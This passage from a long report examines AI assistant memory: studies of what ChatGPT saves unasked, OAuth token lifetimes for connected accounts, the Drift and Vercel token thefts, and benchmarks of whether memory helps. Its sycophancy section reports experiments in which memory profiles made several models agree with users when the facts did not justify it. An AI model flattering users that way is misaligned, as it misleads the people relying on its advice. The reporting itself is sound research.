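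These data also raise doubt about BGR's report that saved memories and chat history were both off by default in the EU. At least 33 of the 48 participants in those four countries must have had saved memories, because only 32 participants lived anywhere else. Either a large majority of the 48 had turned the feature on in their settings, or the European exception applied only to the use of past chats.

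### What the saved memories contained

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify memories containing personal data as the GDPR defines it. It marked 28% of the memories as personal data and 7% as belonging to the GDPR's special categories, which cover subjects such as health and religion and get stronger legal protection. ChatGPT had saved at least one special-category memory for 54% of participants, and something about their health for 35%.

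These percentages are approximate. Two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time on average. The health findings are still awkward for OpenAI, because hardly any of the health memories followed a detectable request.

The researchers also classified 52% of the memories as containing psychological information. One recorded that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions, but most were less revealing. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological memories expressed a desire, which the researchers defined broadly to include ordinary preferences and goals.

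ChatGPT's memories were fairly accurate. The paper reports that 84% of them were directly grounded in what users had said, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's text, counting the user's whole history and earlier memories as part of that text. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%. A longer history offers more words to match, and ChatGPT had written the earlier memories itself.

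In a second, more informative test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. People who checked a sample of 50 agreed with about 94% of these ratings. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said. For example, when a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", the assistant saved a memory that they liked Nirvana, which is a fair guess but could easily be wrong if they were making a playlist for someone else.

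Most of these memories, then, were reasonably faithful to things that users had typed but hadn't asked ChatGPT to keep. Users can therefore have some indirect influence over what it remembers by changing what they type. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword a message so that it reveals less about its author. For instance, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. They report that more than 94% of the reworded messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. The method might help a cautious person, but it removes context that could have improved the answer.

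### Health details in 179,000 conversations

A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026), found a similar result on who starts a memory. It analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Zaman and Hoque chose to study health because some people in these countries use ChatGPT as an informal doctor when clinics are crowded or expensive. Participants uploaded their full histories in February 2026, and software removed names and other identifying details before the analysis.

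The researchers used Llama 3.3, an open model they could run on their own computers, to look for health information and score the privacy risk from 1 to 5. Two people checked 200 cases and found the model right in 94%. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information, and 3.6% scored 4 or 5. A high score could mean someone had named their hospital or disclosed a stigmatised condition.

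The same exports contained 7,051 saved memories, belonging to 766 of the users. The researchers searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and caught misspellings by accepting phrases at least 80% similar to a known command. They chose that threshold after reading 200 messages, because a looser one also matched questions like "do you remember the news?" Of the memories, 4.6% followed a request and ChatGPT had started the other 95.4%. This search was broader than the one Dash and colleagues describe, so the close agreement between the two results makes it less likely that missed keywords explain the earlier one. Both searches would still have missed indirect requests.

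Zaman and Hoque classed 41% of the saved memories as health disclosures, but the category is broad. Of these, 62% held details such as age, gender or occupation, which the researchers counted because people often give them as background to a medical question. Symptoms and stigmatised conditions together made up about 9%, or 260 memories. Since 82% of all saved memories received the lowest risk score, more than half of those classed as health disclosures must have received it too.

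The paper's numbers don't really support its claim that memory disproportionately retains high-risk diagnostic details. The share scoring 4 or 5 was 3.6% among both memories and conversations. Symptoms appeared in 16% of the conversations with health information but only 4% of the health memories, so ChatGPT seems to have filtered out many of them.

The stronger concern is how long the remaining memories last. In one example, with details altered to protect the user, ChatGPT saved that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and has a slight fever in the evenings. The user probably wanted advice for that week, but a saved memory has no end date, so the note could still describe them as ill the following year. When the researchers tried the feature themselves, the "Memory updated" notice didn't appear every time ChatGPT saved something, but they couldn't measure how often this happened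 to the participants.

Both studies cover only the older saved memories. The exports didn't show what ChatGPT's background process had inferred about anyone, and the data for the larger study predate the redesign of June 2026. Since that redesign, ChatGPT largely creates memories without being asked. OpenAI says it now keeps track of whatever details it determines are most important. OpenAI had already moved in that direction in October 2025, when ChatGPT began ranking saved memories by how recent they were and how often the user returned to the topic. Users could switch the ranking off or move items up and down by hand.

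### How much difference a default makes

Nearly all these people could have turned memory off, but they might not have turned it on if it had been off by default. Research in other fields suggests that defaults have a large effect on what people choose.

The best-known measurement comes from retirement saving. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). New employees had to sign up for the retirement plan until 1998, when the company began enrolling them automatically and letting them opt out. Participation among new employees rose from 49% to 86%. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had picked for them, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

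People keep default settings partly out of inertia, since changing a setting takes effort and they put it off. Some also take the default as advice and assume that whoever chose it had a good reason. With AI memory, users may also not know the setting exists. The effect may not be the same size in a chatbot as in a retirement plan, because the chatbot choice takes a few seconds and involves no money. Still, because people tend to keep defaults, a large number of accounts with memory on is poor evidence that their owners wanted it.

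The share of users who switch memory off would be better evidence, but no company appears to have published it, and neither study provides it. In the health audit, 291 of the 1,057 participants had no saved memories, and Zaman and Hoque suggest that some may have disabled the feature. Others may never have said anything that ChatGPT would save. Some participants with saved memories may also have switched the feature off later.

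For at least part of 2025, OpenAI made the use of past chats opt-in in Europe and turned it on automatically for most users elsewhere. OpenAI could compare the two groups to estimate roughly how many people keep memory because they want it and how many keep it because it was already on, though Europeans may feel differently about privacy than other users.

OpenAI has published one related figure, for Health, the part of ChatGPT that connects to medical records and fitness data. In September 2026 it reported that more than 70% of Health users had chosen to let ChatGPT use that data without asking each time. It gave this as its reason for making that setting the default for new connections, unless the user has picked a stricter one. ChatGPT still asks before sensitive actions, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. The change saves most people a step, but up to 30% of Health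 users hadn't chosen that setting, and a new user who shares their caution now has to find the control. Any later count of people with the permissive setting will also be weaker evidence of what users want, because it will include those who never opened the menu.

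## How long do connected accounts, projects and scheduled tasks last?

Most users loosened the Health setting that controls when ChatGPT asks before using a connection, but that setting doesn't control how long the connection lasts. A connection usually lasts until someone ends it. Google and Microsoft cut off access after some months without use, but regular use keeps it active. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to set an end date of its own. Projects and repeating tasks can also continue until the user stops them.

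### How a connector keeps its access

Most connectors use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give one service limited access to their account at another without sharing a password. When someone connects Gmail to ChatGPT, the browser opens a Google page where she signs in and sees the requested permissions. If she agrees, Google issues a code, which OpenAI's servers exchange for two tokens, strings of characters that work like keys.

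The first is an access token, which the software sends with each request for mail. Google ties it to a scope, a list of what it permits, so a token for the calendar won't give access to contacts. The second is a refresh token, which the software can use to get a new access token when the old one expires, but not to read mail.

Access tokens expire quickly. Microsoft's last one hour by default in OneDrive and SharePoint, and Google's also have a limited lifetime. The software renews them in the background, without the user noticing. *Access Token Lifetime*, part of a guide for developers, explains that a service may have no direct way to cancel an access token it has issued. A short lifetime means the software must regularly request a new token, and the service can refuse each request.

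Someone who steals only an access token can use it only until it expires, which under Microsoft's default is an hour at most. The user's consent lasts as long as the refresh token, and Watson (2025), in *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, points out that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on when that token should expire. Watson's draft describes a user setting a time limit when granting access, perhaps because the data is sensitive or because they don't know how long they will use the app. It also allows the provider to impose a limit.

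### What Google and Microsoft allow

| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Limited lifetime | One hour by default in OneDrive and SharePoint |
| Refresh token in regular use | No general end date | No general end date |
| Unused refresh token | Ends after six months | Ends after 90 days for most apps |
| User changes password | Ends if the access covers Gmail | Continues for apps that run on a company's servers |
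| User revokes access | Ends | Ends |

Nango, a company that helps developers connect software, lists the six-month and password rules among the reasons a Google token stops working. Google also limits each account to 100 refresh tokens per app and cancels the oldest without warning when the app obtains another. Refresh tokens for most apps still in testing last only seven days. A short fixed lifetime is therefore technically possible, but Google doesn't apply the seven-day limit to finished apps.

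Microsoft's 90-day limit on refresh tokens restarts each time the software uses its token and receives a new one. When Jo (2022) asked about this on Microsoft's forum, in *Does the refresh token expires after 90 days*, a Microsoft employee confirmed that the 90 days measure inactivity. Microsoft doesn't cancel the old token when it issues the new one, and tells developers to delete it securely. A stolen copy may therefore still work after the legitimate app has switched to a newer token. Some browser-based apps have a stricter limit of 24 hours, which renewal doesn't extend.

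Changing a Microsoft password after a suspected break-in may not cut off a connected assistant, though people often assume it locks everyone out. An assistant that runs on its maker's servers would normally count as what Microsoft calls a confidential client, and tokens issued to such clients keep working when users change their own passwords. The user or an administrator has to revoke them.

### Ten hours of work, a year of access

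Suppose a user needs an assistant to work in her mailbox for an hour at a time, ten times a year. If she granted access for one hour per task, the assistant would have access for 10 hours. If she grants access once and nobody revokes it, the assistant has access for all 8,760 hours of the year, which is 876 times as long. For about 99.9% of that time, it has no work to do there.

If the ten tasks are evenly spaced, they fall about 36 days apart, so the connection never reaches Google's six-month or Microsoft's 90-day inactivity limit. If she did all ten in January, finishing on the 31st, and nothing used the connection afterwards, a Microsoft token would expire around the start of May and a Google one at the end of July.

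Hours of access measure an intruder's opportunity, not the harm done. An intruder could copy a good deal of mail in a few minutes, so one hour of access might do as much harm as a whole year. But someone who stole the stored keys at a random moment would have only a 1 in 876 chance of finding a one-hour grant that still worked, while the unrevoked grant would always work.

### Do assistants ask for consent again?

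ChatGPT and Claude users are asked to reconnect an account when the connection stops working or needs wider access, but apparently not on any schedule. OpenAI doesn't remove existing Google connections when it introduces new permissions, although a user may have to reconnect before using an action that needs one. Anthropic lists expired authentication among the reasons a Claude connector may fail and suggests disconnecting and reconnecting. The authentication presumably expires because of the other service's rules, not because Anthropic has decided to check whether the user still wants the connection.

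Gemini and Copilot differ because the companies that run them already hold much of the data they read. Gemini users connect Gmail within their Google account, and Copilot draws on a work mailbox in Microsoft's system. Neither company appears to publish a schedule for renewing consent.

The first permission request can also be broad. Google advises developers to request each permission only when the user needs it, such as asking for calendar access only after the user presses "Add to Calendar". OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* says that users can choose which Google apps to connect but must approve every permission requested for those apps. Someone who only wants ChatGPT to find receipts may therefore have to grant more access than the search requires.

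OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes permission settings that range from asking the user every time to allowing all actions in some apps. Changing the setting doesn't change the access itself. If a user switches Gmail to "Always ask", ChatGPT needs her approval before it reads her mail, but the connection stays open. Each trade through a financial plugin needs its own confirmation, even if the user has a saved permission.

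A ChatGPT Enterprise customer can ask OpenAI to stop staff from connecting work accounts to personal ChatGPT workspaces, but the restriction applies only to new connections, so any that employees made earlier remain in place.

Some workplace connections don't depend on an employee's consent. Google's service accounts belong to an application instead of a person, and an organisation can use one to access its staff's data. In Claude Tag, a workplace version of Claude, an administrator can add a Google credential of this type. The first credential for a service becomes available in every workspace and channel as soon as the administrator saves it, unless the administrator has limited where it applies.

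### What disconnecting removes

Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT stops access through that account but doesn't delete what ChatGPT has already obtained. Suppose the illustrator who connected her mailbox for a tax return disconnects it in October. ChatGPT can no longer search her mail or watch for new messages, but the April chat still quotes her receipts, any file she saved from it remains, and ChatGPT's memory may still include details from an email.

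The opposite mistake, assuming that erasing memory also ends an app's connection, may be more serious. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns that turning memory off, deleting a memory or deleting a conversation doesn't disconnect an app. A user could erase everything ChatGPT remembers from her email, and ChatGPT could still read the email.

| What the user does in ChatGPT | Access to the account | Information already obtained |
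|---|---|---|
| Disconnects the app | Ends for that account | Stays in chats, saved files and memory |
| Sets the app to "Always ask" | Continues, subject to approval | Stays |
| Turns memory off | Continues | Past chats stay |
| Deletes the conversation | Continues | The chat goes, but a separate saved memory may stay |

Disconnecting an account at work may not end all of ChatGPT's access. An administrator can have ChatGPT index selected company files in advance, and this indexing can continue for other authorised users after one employee disconnects. A person with two connected Google accounts has to disconnect both.

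Claude works similarly. Disconnecting an account ends Claude's access immediately, but the data it retrieved stays with the chat. Anthropic tells users to delete the chat if they want to delete that data.

According to Mistral AI's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a Connector*, there is nothing to delete when a user disconnects a service such as Gmail, because the assistant reads it at the moment of the request and stores no lasting copy. However, an answer that quotes an email presumably stays in the conversation, which would make the difference from Claude smaller than it sounds.

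### Projects without an end date

A project in ChatGPT or Claude is a named workspace with its own files, instructions and conversations, and it normally lasts until the user deletes it. Someone buying a house might upload a survey and a mortgage offer, and tell the assistant to assume a budget of £350,000. A year after she moves in, the documents are still there, and a new chat about repairs still assumes the £350,000 budget.

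Claude's separate project memories and ChatGPT's project-only option can keep mortgage details out of an unrelated chat, but neither shortens the time the information is stored. OpenAI tells healthcare customers that project-only memory changes where ChatGPT can use information, but doesn't make it acceptable to enter patients' records while using the newer memory system.

Closing a project also doesn't disconnect the apps a user connected for it. Users connect apps to their ChatGPT account through the settings, so if the house buyer connects Gmail to find messages from her solicitor, she can also use it in chats outside the project. When the purchase is complete, she has to close the project and disconnect Gmail separately.

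### Tasks that run while the user is away

A scheduled task lets ChatGPT work when the user isn't there. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists a limit of three active tasks on the Free and Go plans, five on Plus, and fifteen on Pro and Enterprise. Free users can run a repeating task at most once a day, and paying users at most once an hour.

None of these limits restricts how long a task can continue. OpenAI illustrates the settings with a reminder about a mother's birthday that is set never to end. Having no end date makes sense for a birthday but less sense for a monthly search for business receipts, because the user may stop being self-employed and forget that the search exists.

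Tasks can also start when something happens in a connected account, such as a new email or a message in a Slack channel. A user's event-triggered tasks can together run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day, so they could run at the hourly limit for all 24 hours.

Some tasks stop by themselves. One that tracks a parcel can end when the parcel arrives. A task also pauses if ChatGPT needs the user's approval for an action, or if the user archives or deletes the chat attached to it. OpenAI says inactive tasks may also pause, but doesn't say after how long. When the company relaunched the feature in 2026, The Decoder reported that tasks pause when the user goes inactive. The user can resume a paused task, and pausing it doesn't disconnect the account.

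A scheduled task can extend the life of the connection it depends on. Google lets a token go unused for six months, and that period restarts each time the illustrator's monthly search reads her Gmail. If she stopped using ChatGPT, the task might eventually pause, and Google would end the access six months after the token's last use. But if she kept chatting about other things, the task and the connection could continue long after she had forgotten them.

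Users don't always create these tasks themselves. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's Finances feature may add a "Weekly finances update". The user can pause or delete it, but someone who only wanted to ask one question about last month's spending could end up with a repeating task.

Frequent tasks also weaken the argument from access hours. An hourly task runs 8,760 times a year, so a one-hour grant for each run would add up to the whole year. OpenAI's dots, which run continuously in the cloud, are even less like the ten-hour example, because a dot asked to watch for price increases has no obvious point at which it finishes. For work like that, a fixed end date or a narrower permission would limit access more than ending it with the task.

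### Two thefts of lasting tokens

The best-documented theft of this kind involved Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to find sales leads among visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected the chatbot to customers' other software, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. According to The Record, investigators found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, which stored its code, from March to June 2025. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

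Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the data thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The attacker exported records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. The attacker exploited no flaw in Salesforce itself, since the requests carried valid tokens. On 9 August the attacker also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that customers had connected to Drift.

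Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attackers also stole tokens for hundreds of other online services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. The security specialist Joshua Wright told Krebs on Security that attacks like this often go unnoticed because the intruder uses only access that a legitimate user already has.

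Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known data theft. The tokens had been valid for longer than that, but their age depended on when each customer had connected Drift, and the investigators don't appear to have published a range. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the security company, one of the victims, as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, but it still had a token to cancel when it learned of the breach.

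If access had ended with the contract, the intruder could not have reached SpyCloud's Salesforce records. Customers still using Drift would have gained less, because a chatbot that answers website visitors around the clock always needs access. The user with ten separate hours of work a year would have been better off than either. An intruder who stayed for ten days would have had a little over a one in four chance of being there during at least one of those hours, and could then have used the grant for at most an hour.

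A smaller theft in 2026 started with permissions granted by one employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and software. In June 2025, Context.ai had released an office product whose AI agents could act in users' other applications. The employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All", according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer.

In March 2026 an intruder in Context.ai's systems probably took some users' tokens, and used one of the tokens to take over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. From there, according to Vercel (2026), the intruder got into Vercel's own systems and read settings that some customers had not marked as sensitive. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in such settings, so Vercel told the affected customers to replace theirs immediately.

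The employee's grant was at most about nine months old, because the product had existed for only that long. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) says that companies rarely review such grants after first approving them and that the grants survive a change of password. The second point is too general for Google accounts, where changing the password ends access that covers Gmail. But the employee would have needed a reason to change it, and Context.ai didn't realise that the intruder had probably taken tokens until Vercel gave it new information in April. Context.ai had already shut the product down in March, but closing an app's servers doesn't by itself cancel a user's permission, which someone still has to revoke in the Google account.

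## Does memory make assistants more useful?

Users accept risks like these because an assistant that remembers is supposed to be more useful. It might save them from repeating themselves, give answers that fit their circumstances, continue a long project from one week to the next, or make fewer mistakes. Companies and researchers have mostly measured whether an assistant can recall a fact from an earlier chat, and assistants have become much better at that. There is less evidence that memory helps users, and in several experiments stored information made the answers worse.

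### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory with prompts whose best answer depends on something the user said earlier, and scores whether the reply uses that information correctly. It compared the systems that paying users had in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Decoder reported these results:

| What OpenAI tested | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
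| Following preferences | 31.4% | – | 71.3% |
| Staying current as time passes | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder doesn't date the 31.4% figure, but it presumably belongs to the 2024 system.

In one of OpenAI's examples, an underwater photographer asks what to buy so that the camera can control the flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and warns that the camera, housing and flash must all be compatible. With memory, it names the photographer's camera, housing and two flashes, recommends a particular trigger, and adds that probably no single trigger will work fully with both flashes. The second answer is plainly better, but the photographer could have got it by listing the equipment in the question, so memory either saved a line of typing or helped someone who wouldn't have thought to include those details.

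The figures compare OpenAI's memory systems with one another, not with ChatGPT without memory. They also cover only prompts where the past matters, so they don't show how often such prompts come up or whether personal details turn up needlessly in answers to other prompts. Even the 2026 system failed about a quarter of the prompts that tested whether it stayed current.

### Turning memory on and off

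Other researchers have compared models with and without memory. Many use LoCoMo and LongMemEval, which *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes as the two most widely used public benchmarks for memory of long conversations. LoCoMo has 1,540 questions about conversations that span many sessions. LongMemEval has 500 questions, including some about facts that later changed and some that the model should decline to answer because the user never gave the information.

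In *AI YOU Town* (2026), removing memory cut GPT-5.4's score on 300 LoCoMo questions from 0.628 to 0.417. A large drop is expected because the questions are about earlier conversations. The model still kept about two-thirds of its score, presumably by guessing sensibly.

The benefit seems to disappear when a question doesn't depend on the user's past. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) compares accuracy with memory on and off across eight pairs of datasets, with tasks such as answering questions about long documents and graduate-level multiple choice. Memory raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.1 to 4.6, so the true effect could be zero. The experiment used several cooperating models rather than a consumer chatbot, but many everyday requests, such as explaining a tax rule or fixing a spreadsheet formula, are just as self-contained.

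*Memory Makes the Difference* (2026) reports experiments in which relevant memories generally made models' answers more accurate. Irrelevant memories brought no clear improvement, though the models often repeated them. Retrieved memories also tended to make the models less accurate about the wider world. With more context, the models made more specific claims and so had more chances to be wrong.

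### What users notice

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) is the closest thing to a long trial with real users. It gave 40 people an AI diary companion called Luke for four months. Luke ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. In each of the 1,872 sessions, the software randomly chose one of seven memory set-ups. The simplest gave Luke only a summary of earlier conversations, and the others added past messages, up to the full history. Users rated each session from 1 to 7.

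On existing recall benchmarks, accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full history, but users were no more satisfied. The researchers excluded 11 people from the satisfaction analysis, mostly because their ratings hardly varied. Among the rest, average satisfaction under every set-up was within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary-only average. The full history required 22 times as much input text.

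The experiment suggests that once an assistant has a decent summary, users barely notice the rest. Every set-up included the summary, so the experiment can't show what happens with no memory.

One reason may be that clear references to earlier conversations were rare. The researchers found 147, in about 3.5% of sessions. They searched for explicit signs such as "as I mentioned before", so they would have missed cases where a memory improved an answer without being mentioned.

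Luke also often failed to use information it had. One user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended. Luke wished her a peaceful moment but named no music, although the same model could list the artists when the researchers asked directly. The researchers tested 72 moments when a user had referred to the past. With the full history, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions correctly, but its natural replies used only 7.9% of the facts. A good reply needn't mention every fact, but only 22.2% of replies showed any memory of the topic. Sumida and colleagues found a similar gap in stronger models.

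When Luke did pick up on such a reference, users rated the session about half a standard deviation higher. This is a correlation from only 48 sessions, but it fits the common complaint about having to explain things twice. When Luke brought up the past unprompted, satisfaction didn't depend on whether the reminder was accurate or appropriate, which is a small reason for caution about proactive agents such as OpenAI's dots.

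In interviews, users describe benefits that recall tests don't measure. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) liked not having to repeat background during long or complicated tasks, and some enjoyed a sense of closeness. The users of AI companions interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) also valued the continuity, which led them to disclose more over time. The 20 ChatGPT users interviewed for *AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) saw memory as good for building a relationship, but most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what ChatGPT had remembered. Interviews with so few people can't show how common these reactions are, but they suggest that people can value a memory without knowing what it contains.

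### Facts that have quietly expired

Suppose someone tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg at basketball. They haven't said that they've stopped cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should infer that they have. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 cases like this and tested models with three prompts for each. One asked directly whether the old fact still held. Another assumed that it did, for example by requesting a bike maintenance plan. The last was an ordinary request, such as planning the commute, that mentioned neither fact.

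Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models tested in May 2026, with 55.2% overall, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Newer models may do better. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro differed sharply by question:

| Type of change | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact changes (a new lease implies a move) | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| One change implies another (a broken leg rules out cycling) | 69% | 14% | 55% |

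A model can therefore recognise that a fact is out of date and still go along with a user who assumes that it isn't.

OpenAI addresses stale memories with better synthesis, and its score for staying current rose by 23 points in a year. Chao and colleagues tested a similar idea with a prototype called CUPMEM. After each session, it compares what the user said with the stored memories and marks each affected memory as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. CUPMEM raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, from 8.7% to 68.0%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

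That is good evidence for synthesis, but the prototype did much better on questions that mentioned the old fact, where it scored between 75% and 91%, than on ordinary requests. On those it scored 32% for the simpler changes and 43% for the harder ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on both. Users mostly make ordinary requests, which are also where an outdated memory is hardest to spot.

Synthesis also depends on what the user tells the assistant. Even an excellent system can't correct the note that the illustrator is self-employed if she never mentions her new job. An expiry date on the note would catch the error, and so would occasionally asking her whether it is still true.

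### Right about the user, wrong for the question

Even an accurate, current memory can make an answer worse. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) calls over-personalisation a central challenge for personalised agents, and includes cases where a system keeps mentioning a preference the user is tired of hearing about. Google's example of an Australian itinerary built around coffee shops is a mild case of the same problem.

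*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 1,700 questions designed to provoke such mistakes. It compared six models with and without memory, using four memory systems. Adding memory cut the overall score by between 26.2% and 61.1%.

Part of that drop follows from the design, since a model that knows nothing about the user can hardly mention irrelevant personal details. The questions containing false claims are more informative. On a scale where 100 means the model fully resists the claim, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and 39 with simple retrieval of past conversations.

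Better recall didn't bring better judgement. With GPT-4o-mini, a memory system called MemOS scored 78% on LoCoMo, against 49% for simple retrieval, but it scored lower than simple retrieval on OP-Bench, 42 against 56. A company that chose a memory system by its recall score could end up with the more intrusive one. The researchers found that the memory systems retrieved something even when nothing stored was relevant. The models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much weight, relative to its length, as the user's question.

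Old instructions can also carry over into tasks where they don't belong. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes a case where a user has previously required a strict template for safety-critical work, then asks for a quick local check that needs only a battery voltage as a plain number. The model answers "11.84" without memory but produces the full template with it.

Across 1,050 cases, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 85% without memory and 71% with the best of five memory methods. Wang and colleagues designed every case as a trap, so we can infer little from the drop about how often memory hurts performance in normal use. In one group of cases, the score was 92% with no history, 94% with a history that had no trap, and 31% with a history that had one, so extra history is not harmful in itself. Telling the model to consider whether a memory applied raised one memory system's score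 by 14.9 points.

### Does an assistant that knows you agree with you more?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without a memory profile drawn from a student's chats, and measured how often the advice avoided finding any fault with the person asking.

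The profiles increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although the raw conversations made Llama more agreeable.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement that the facts or the situation didn't justify, by 7 percentage points on average. It rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

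A profile of a different person made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to personal details that fitted the message. The effect of the right profile fell to 3.9 points when a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message. An assistant that loads a profile at the start of each chat may therefore be most agreeable in its first replies.

Neither experiment used the memory that ChatGPT or Claude builds for its own users, so the percentages don't apply directly to those products. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that a model can have a profile without becoming noticeably more agreeable. For models that do become more agreeable, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement.

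### How long does a useful memory need to last?

None of these experiments gave some users a memory that expired and others one that didn't, so there is no direct measurement of how much less useful an expiry date would make an assistant. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) provide the best indirect evidence in *From Recall to Forgetting*. They simulated conversations spanning a week, a month and a quarter for ten invented professionals whose preferences, activities and goals kept changing.

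Their score is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, minus a penalty for using outdated ones. The penalty is the share of outdated facts that the answer wrongly uses, multiplied by the proportion of all the checked facts that are outdated. For example, if an answer should include six current facts and avoid two outdated ones, but includes five of the six and uses one of the two, it scores 5/6 minus 1/2 × 2/8, or about 0.71.

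All six memory systems remembered less well after three months than after a week. LangMem, one of the strongest, fell from 71 to 39 out of 100. The average penalty for outdated facts grew by about 60%. Researchers examined 25 bad recommendations by hand and traced 16 to a preference the system should have dropped.

However, each simulated user has about 155 sessions in a week, or 22 a day, whereas the average participant in the diary experiment had 47 in four months. The decline therefore reflects the amount of material more than the passing of time, and a light user might take years to reach the same point. The memory systems also relied on GPT-4o-mini, and a better model might handle more material.

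The same experiment accidentally tested the effect of forgetting, because some models worked directly from the conversations, without a memory system, and the longer histories no longer fitted in their context windows. GPT-5.2's recommendations were almost as good after a quarter (53) as after a week (55). Its recall of specific facts was poor throughout, scoring about 25 after a week and 23 after a quarter. Losing much of the record seems to have done little harm to recommendations, for which many answers are acceptable, but it could still harm tasks that need an exact fact.

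The benefits in these studies and in OpenAI's examples need quite different lifetimes:

| What the user gains | How long the information must last | Effect of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not having to repeat an allergy or a preferred name | Years | Lost, unless the user can exempt a few items |
| Help with a cough, a trip or a deadline | Days or weeks | Little or none |
| Continuity in a long report or a house purchase | Until the project ends | None, if the limit follows the project |
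| An explanation of an old tax figure | Possibly years | Lost, unless the user keeps a record |
| A companion that knows the user's life | As long as the user wants it | Much of the benefit lost |

An assistant may not need an archive of every conversation to remember the facts worth keeping for years. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compares models that use full conversation transcripts with models that use short facts extracted from them. On most benchmarks, the models recalled more from the transcripts, but the gap was smaller for stable facts such as preferences, habits and personal history. A short list that the user can check would cover many of these.

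Projects need more detail, because a summary may drop a figure that later matters, but most projects end. Keeping the full text after that doesn't guarantee that the assistant can use it. In the *MemTrace* (2026) tests, models working from long histories answered questions about recent facts well but became less accurate as the facts aged. For the illustrator, a short note of her reasoning, saved with the tax return, would be more dependable than relying on the assistant to find the right conversation years later.

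Limiting memory to a few weeks would do much less to reduce sycophancy. The profiles that made Gemini 2.5 Pro much more agreeable came from only two weeks of chats, and the profile in Meta's experiment was one paragraph long. Someone who wants a frank second opinion would do better to ask in a temporary chat that doesn't use memory.

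## What do companies gain when an assistant remembers?

A temporary chat may give franker advice, but it is worth less to the company. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, temporary chats carry no advertisements, and OpenAI doesn't train its models on them. An ordinary chat gives the user a reason to stay, and the company may also use it to choose ads or train new models. If the company fails, the chat becomes one of the assets it can sell. Terms of service and court filings are good evidence that companies can use conversations in these ways, but there is very little evidence of how much money each use brings in.

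### Reasons to stay

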